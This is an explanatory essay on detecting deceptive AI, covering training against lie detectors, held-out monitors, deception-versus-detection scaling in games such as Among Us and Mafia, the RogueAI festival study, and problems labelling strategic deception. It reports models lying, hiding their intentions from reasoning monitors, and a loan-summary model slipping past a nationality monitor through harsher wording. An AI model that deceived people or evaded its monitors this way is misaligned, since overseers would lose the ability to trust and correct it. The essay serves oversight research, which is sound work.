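The case for keeping a monitor out of training is that the developer needs it to check whether training worked. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi argues that a developer should train only on a model's final output, never on the methods used to work out what the model is doing. Once training rewards a model for passing the monitor, an honest model and an evasive one both pass, so the developer can no longer use the monitor to tell them apart.

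But a developer who never trains on the monitor's verdicts gives up a way to make the model more honest. In Cundy and Gleave's setup, cheap labellers without a detector would always reward lying. Suppose a model trained on their labels lied in 90% of its answers, about as often as models trained with weak detectors did. It would tell 900 lies in 1,000 answers, and a detector with 91% recall that wasn't used in training would catch 819 and miss 81. The model trained with a 95%-recall detector told about 80 lies in 1,000 answers, and probably nearly all of them would get past that detector.

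The number of undetected lies is about the same in both cases. In the first, the developer can see that the model is unfit for use, but has no honest model. In the second, the model is much more useful, but the detector's results make it seem almost always honest.

Light training against a monitor may help without ruining the monitor. *CoT Monitoring* found that adding a monitor of the reasoning to the reward produced more capable and better-behaved models as long as the training pressure was low. With more pressure, models learned to keep their intentions out of the reasoning. Cundy and Gleave also cite an earlier project that reduced flattery with a probe. They recommend using a detector in training only if its recall is above 90%, the training method leaves little room for trial and error, and the model stays close to an honest starting point.

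They also advise keeping a second monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first. This works best if the two monitors rely on different evidence, because similar probes might share blind spots. But repeatedly retraining the model until the second monitor stops raising an alarm would select for models that pass both.

Other ways to train for honesty don't use a monitor's verdicts, so the monitor remains available as an independent check. Casey and colleagues tested a method that trains a model towards honest answers while deliberately disturbing its input. In their game, the trained version of an open model, Qwen3.6-27B, behaved deceptively in 6% of 49 runs, although one game is a narrow test.

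### Does deceiving improve faster than detecting?

Even a monitor that is never used in training can fall behind if models' ability to deceive improves faster than their ability to detect deception. Games that score the two skills separately can measure the difference.

In the party game Among Us, crew members try to identify a few hidden impostors, who lie about what they have been doing. Satvik Golechha and Adrià Garriga-Alonso built a version for language models in 2025 and rated 18 models in both roles. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results, were comparatively much better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Probes that read the models' activations detected it well, with AUCs above 0.95, so the deception left traces even though the players were weak at detecting it.

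Joshua Engels and colleagues studied the question more generally in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025). They used Elo ratings, which come from chess, to express each side's skill. If the detector's rating is D points above the deceiver's, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

They then estimated how much each skill rises with a model's general ability. Suppose both sides start level and switch to a model 400 points better in general ability. If deceiving improves by 1 point for every general point and detecting by 0.8, the detector falls 80 points behind and wins only 39% of the time. If the rates are swapped, it wins 61% of the time. Each skill eventually levels off in their mathematical model, so a trend may not continue for ever.

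The four games gave very different results. The researchers estimated how often a weaker model could successfully oversee one that was 400 points stronger, using models of intermediate strength as stepping stones. The weaker model succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate, but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three games, which included Mafia, a game much like Among Us, and one about finding hidden flaws in computer code. Whether detectors keep up therefore seems to depend heavily on the task.

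People may be no better than models at detecting deceptive AI. In *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026), visitors to an Italian science festival questioned two AI agents about a fictional crime. Both ran on GPT-4.1, and one had permission to lie. Players picked the right agent in 235 of 415 games (56.6%), while guessing would give 50%.

A simple classifier that used only the style of the answers was right 75.6% of the time. The deceptive agent used cautious words such as "perhaps" in 30% of its answers, compared with the truthful agent's 17%, and asked the player three times as many questions. Choosing the agent that used fewer words was right 60.8% of the time, only 17 more games than the players got right.

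In 65% of games, players asked both agents nearly the same questions, and in 43% they asked about specific facts of the case, but neither approach clearly improved their accuracy. Players who accused an agent directly did worse than those who didn't (50.6% against 60.2%). Comparing players with the classifier is somewhat unfair, because the classifier learned from hundreds of games with known answers, while a typical player saw only one game. The classifier also faced the same model and the same three stories throughout, and a deceptive agent trained against it could easily stop hedging.

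### Do newer models change the picture?

These game results all come from models that are now old. Casey and colleagues tested eight newer ones in November 2026, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. In their game, four agents choose between four rooms. Three rooms contain food, which is worth more to an agent that doesn't have to share it. An agent that chooses the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. Only one agent knows which room is dangerous, and nobody tells it to lie.

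The informed agent behaved deceptively in 73% of 392 games. The rate ranged from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. More capable models within a family were not more honest. Claude Sonnet 5, the least capable of the three Claude models, had the lowest rate among them, at 59%. Some of the deception was only silence, which many other studies would not count as deception.

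Agents in the game could also lose by being too suspicious. When an informed agent gave an honest warning, the others often challenged it, and those that did entered the dangerous room twice as often as those that didn't.

These results show that the newest models still deceive without instructions. They measure how often models deceive, not how well they do it or how well other models detect it, so they don't show whether deception or detection is improving faster. On monitoring in general, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a December report for the UK AI Security Institute, finds that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

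### Scoring a monitor without knowing what the model intended

Researchers who test an image detector know which images are fake because they made them or traced their origin. To test a monitor for strategic deception, researchers need to establish what the model believed and what it was trying to do. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have too few examples where they can be confident of both.

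They use three examples to illustrate the problem. A stick insect misleads predators just by its appearance. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out to play. It may have learned that whining opens doors, without any idea of what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs to influence what the opponent thinks. Only the poker player is deceiving strategically, but the dog can look much the same.

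In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, developers trained a model to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It may have been hiding its reasons, or it may have just picked up a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely because the training task was so narrow.

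Role-play also makes it harder to tell whether a false statement is a lie. Models usually avoid lying, so researchers often put them in fictional situations that encourage it. RogueAI assigned one agent the deceptive role, so the researchers knew which agent was allowed to lie. But an agent that plays a suspect in a game may not be trying to deceive anyone about the real world. A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe, so a false answer may be sincere.

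Unreliable labels can make a worse monitor look better. Suppose a test contains 100 conversations labelled deceptive, of which 60 are strategic deception and 40 are role-play. A monitor that flags all 60 cases of strategic deception and none of the role-play has a measured recall of 60%. Another that flags all the role-play but only 30 of the strategic cases scores 70%, although it misses half of them.

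The same doubt applies to Cundy and Gleave's AUC of 0.993. Other AI models were instructed to write the lies in their dataset, and the probe read Llama's activations while Llama processed them. The figure therefore shows that a probe can recognise answers that contradict the conversation, but not how well it would recognise a model's own plan to deceive.

Researchers can get better evidence by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour changes. If the dog stops whining when its owner is clearly sceptical, it may be keeping track of what the owner believes. Similarly, a researcher could tell the chatbot that the financial officer has already read the log. A chatbot that lies to influence beliefs should then have little reason to deny the incident, while one that denies incidents out of habit would probably keep denying it.

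Researchers can also test for false statements instead of intentions, but they still need to know what the model believes. Alternatively, they can take labels from the model's written reasoning. Smith and colleagues consider this method sound for the models of 2025 but perhaps not for later ones. In Google's run, labels based on what the model openly wrote would have missed 11% of the shortcuts at the start and 36% at the end.
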